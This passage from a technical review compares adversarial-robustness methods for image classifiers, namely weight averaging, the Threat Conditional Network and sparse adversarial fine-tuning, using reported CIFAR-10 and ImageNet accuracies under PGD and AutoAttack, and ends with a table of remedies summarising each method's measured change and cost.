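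The separate averages had an advantage over the other models because Croce and colleagues chose each from 460 combinations using 1,000 labelled images from the test distribution, though about 100 would have been enough. For the shape-texture set, they chose the average using all 1,280 images, so its score is probably too high. The single average for all sets scored slightly below AdvProp. The comparison doesn't include accuracy under attack for any of the averages, so it can't show whether the gains on shifted data are compatible with robustness.

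### One network for a range of budgets

Hou and Liu's own method, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), trains one network for budgets from 0 to 8/255. The budget ε enters as a second input. Sine and cosine functions turn it into a vector, from which a small network computes a scale and an offset for each channel:

$$F_\varepsilon(x) = \big(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon)\big)\odot F(x) + B(\varepsilon)$$

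Here F(x) is a layer's output and ⊙ is channel-wise multiplication. This extends the separate scales and offsets of dual batch normalisation from two settings to a continuous range. The changes in scale are small; in the fourth layer, the reported factor falls from 1.071 at ε = 0 to 1.036 at ε = 8/255.

Hou and Liu draw the perturbation budget for each training example from five values, including zero, and give the network that value as an input. When they drew all five equally often, a fifth of the examples were clean and clean accuracy was 92.08%. Drawing zero three times as often as each of the other values made 43% of the examples clean and raised clean accuracy to 93.85%. It also raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 43.45% to 45.16%, but with a WideResNet-28-10 the same change lowered PGD accuracy from 48.27% to 45.36%.

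These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with both attacks at 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 88.51 | 36.57 | 26.78 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.07 | 43.10 | 31.29 |
| TCN, set to the actual budget | 93.85 | 45.16 | 25.28 |
| TCN, always set to 8/255 | 87.44 | 45.16 | 25.28 |

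The user must give TCN the threat level at test time. With the level set to zero, TCN had only 11.68% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. A user who doesn't know whether an image is perturbed therefore has to use the high setting and accept 87.44% clean accuracy. Hou and Liu leave detecting an unknown threat level to future work.

Even at that setting, TCN beats adversarial training at 8/255 on clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. But its accuracy under AutoAttack is 6.0 points lower, and ordinary adversarial training at 4/255 beats it on both measures. Hou and Liu write that TCN matches or surpasses the best specialised network at every budget under every attack, but their AutoAttack results contradict this at three of the four non-zero budgets.

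### Fine-tuning a small share of the weights

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) presents sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT). SAFT starts with a pretrained network and records the average size of each weight's gradient during one epoch of adversarial training. It then fine-tunes only the 5% of weights with the largest averages and keeps the rest at their pretrained values. In transformers, it selects only from the attention and feed-forward matrices, so the selected weights make up 3.6% of a ViT-B.

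On CIFAR-10, the 5% of ViT-B weights with the largest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. Setting the top 5% to zero in an adversarially fine-tuned network cut its accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, but also cut its clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. The weights that matter most for robustness evidently matter for clean accuracy too.

| ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Most severe corruptions, under PGD (%) |
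|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.04 | 41.16 | 76.16 | 25.21 |
| LoRA | 79.51 | 38.63 | 70.73 | 26.79 |
| SAFT | 82.55 | 41.61 | 73.98 | 27.86 |

SAFT beats LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Compared with updating every weight, SAFT is 2.5 points less accurate on clean images but half a point more robust. It is less accurate on corrupted images, except when they are also attacked. SAFT does better in this comparison with the TRADES loss, gaining 0.8 points of clean accuracy and losing 0.3 under AutoAttack.

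SAFT reduced peak memory use from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB because the optimiser stores information only for the selected weights. Each training step takes as long as before because it still computes every gradient, and choosing the weights takes an extra epoch. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAFT does not eliminate the trade-off and usually has lower clean accuracy than full adversarial training.

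### Remedies by cause

The table includes the main remedies from earlier experiments. Changes are in percentage points, and robust accuracy is under AutoAttack unless stated otherwise.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Measured change | Extra cost | Tested on shifted data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | Too few training images | CIFAR-10: clean +6.7, robust +10.2 | An image generator and up to 50 million images | Yes; networks trained this way are among the better ones |
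| AdvProp | One set of normalisation layers for two tasks | ImageNet: clean +0.7; the clean layers are not robust | Attacks and a second batch during training | Yes; better on all three sets |
| HAT | Margins wider than the budget | CIFAR-100, against TRADES: clean +3.8, robust −0.8 | A standard network and helper images | Yes; robust accuracy fell by 46 under Gaussian noise |
| MeanSparse | Leftover non-robust variation in features | CIFAR-10: robust +1.6 as published, −0.6 after correction | One pass over the training data and a search for α | Main results cover ordinary test sets |
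| MixedNUTS | Low-confidence mistakes of the robust network | CIFAR-100: clean +7.9, robust −0.9 | A second network, 25% to 101% more computation | Main results cover ordinary test sets |
| Weight averaging | Different shifts favour different kinds of robustness | Mean of eight ImageNet sets: +8.4 over standard training; robust accuracy not given | Fine-tuned copies and labelled images from each shift | Yes |
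| TCN, set to 8/255 | Conflict between training budgets | CIFAR-10: clean +3.4, robust −6.0 | 4.6% more parameters | No |
| SAFT | Unnecessary changes to pretrained weights | CIFAR-10: clean −2.5, robust +0.5 | One extra epoch, but 15% less memory | Yes; less accurate without an attack, more accurate under PGD |
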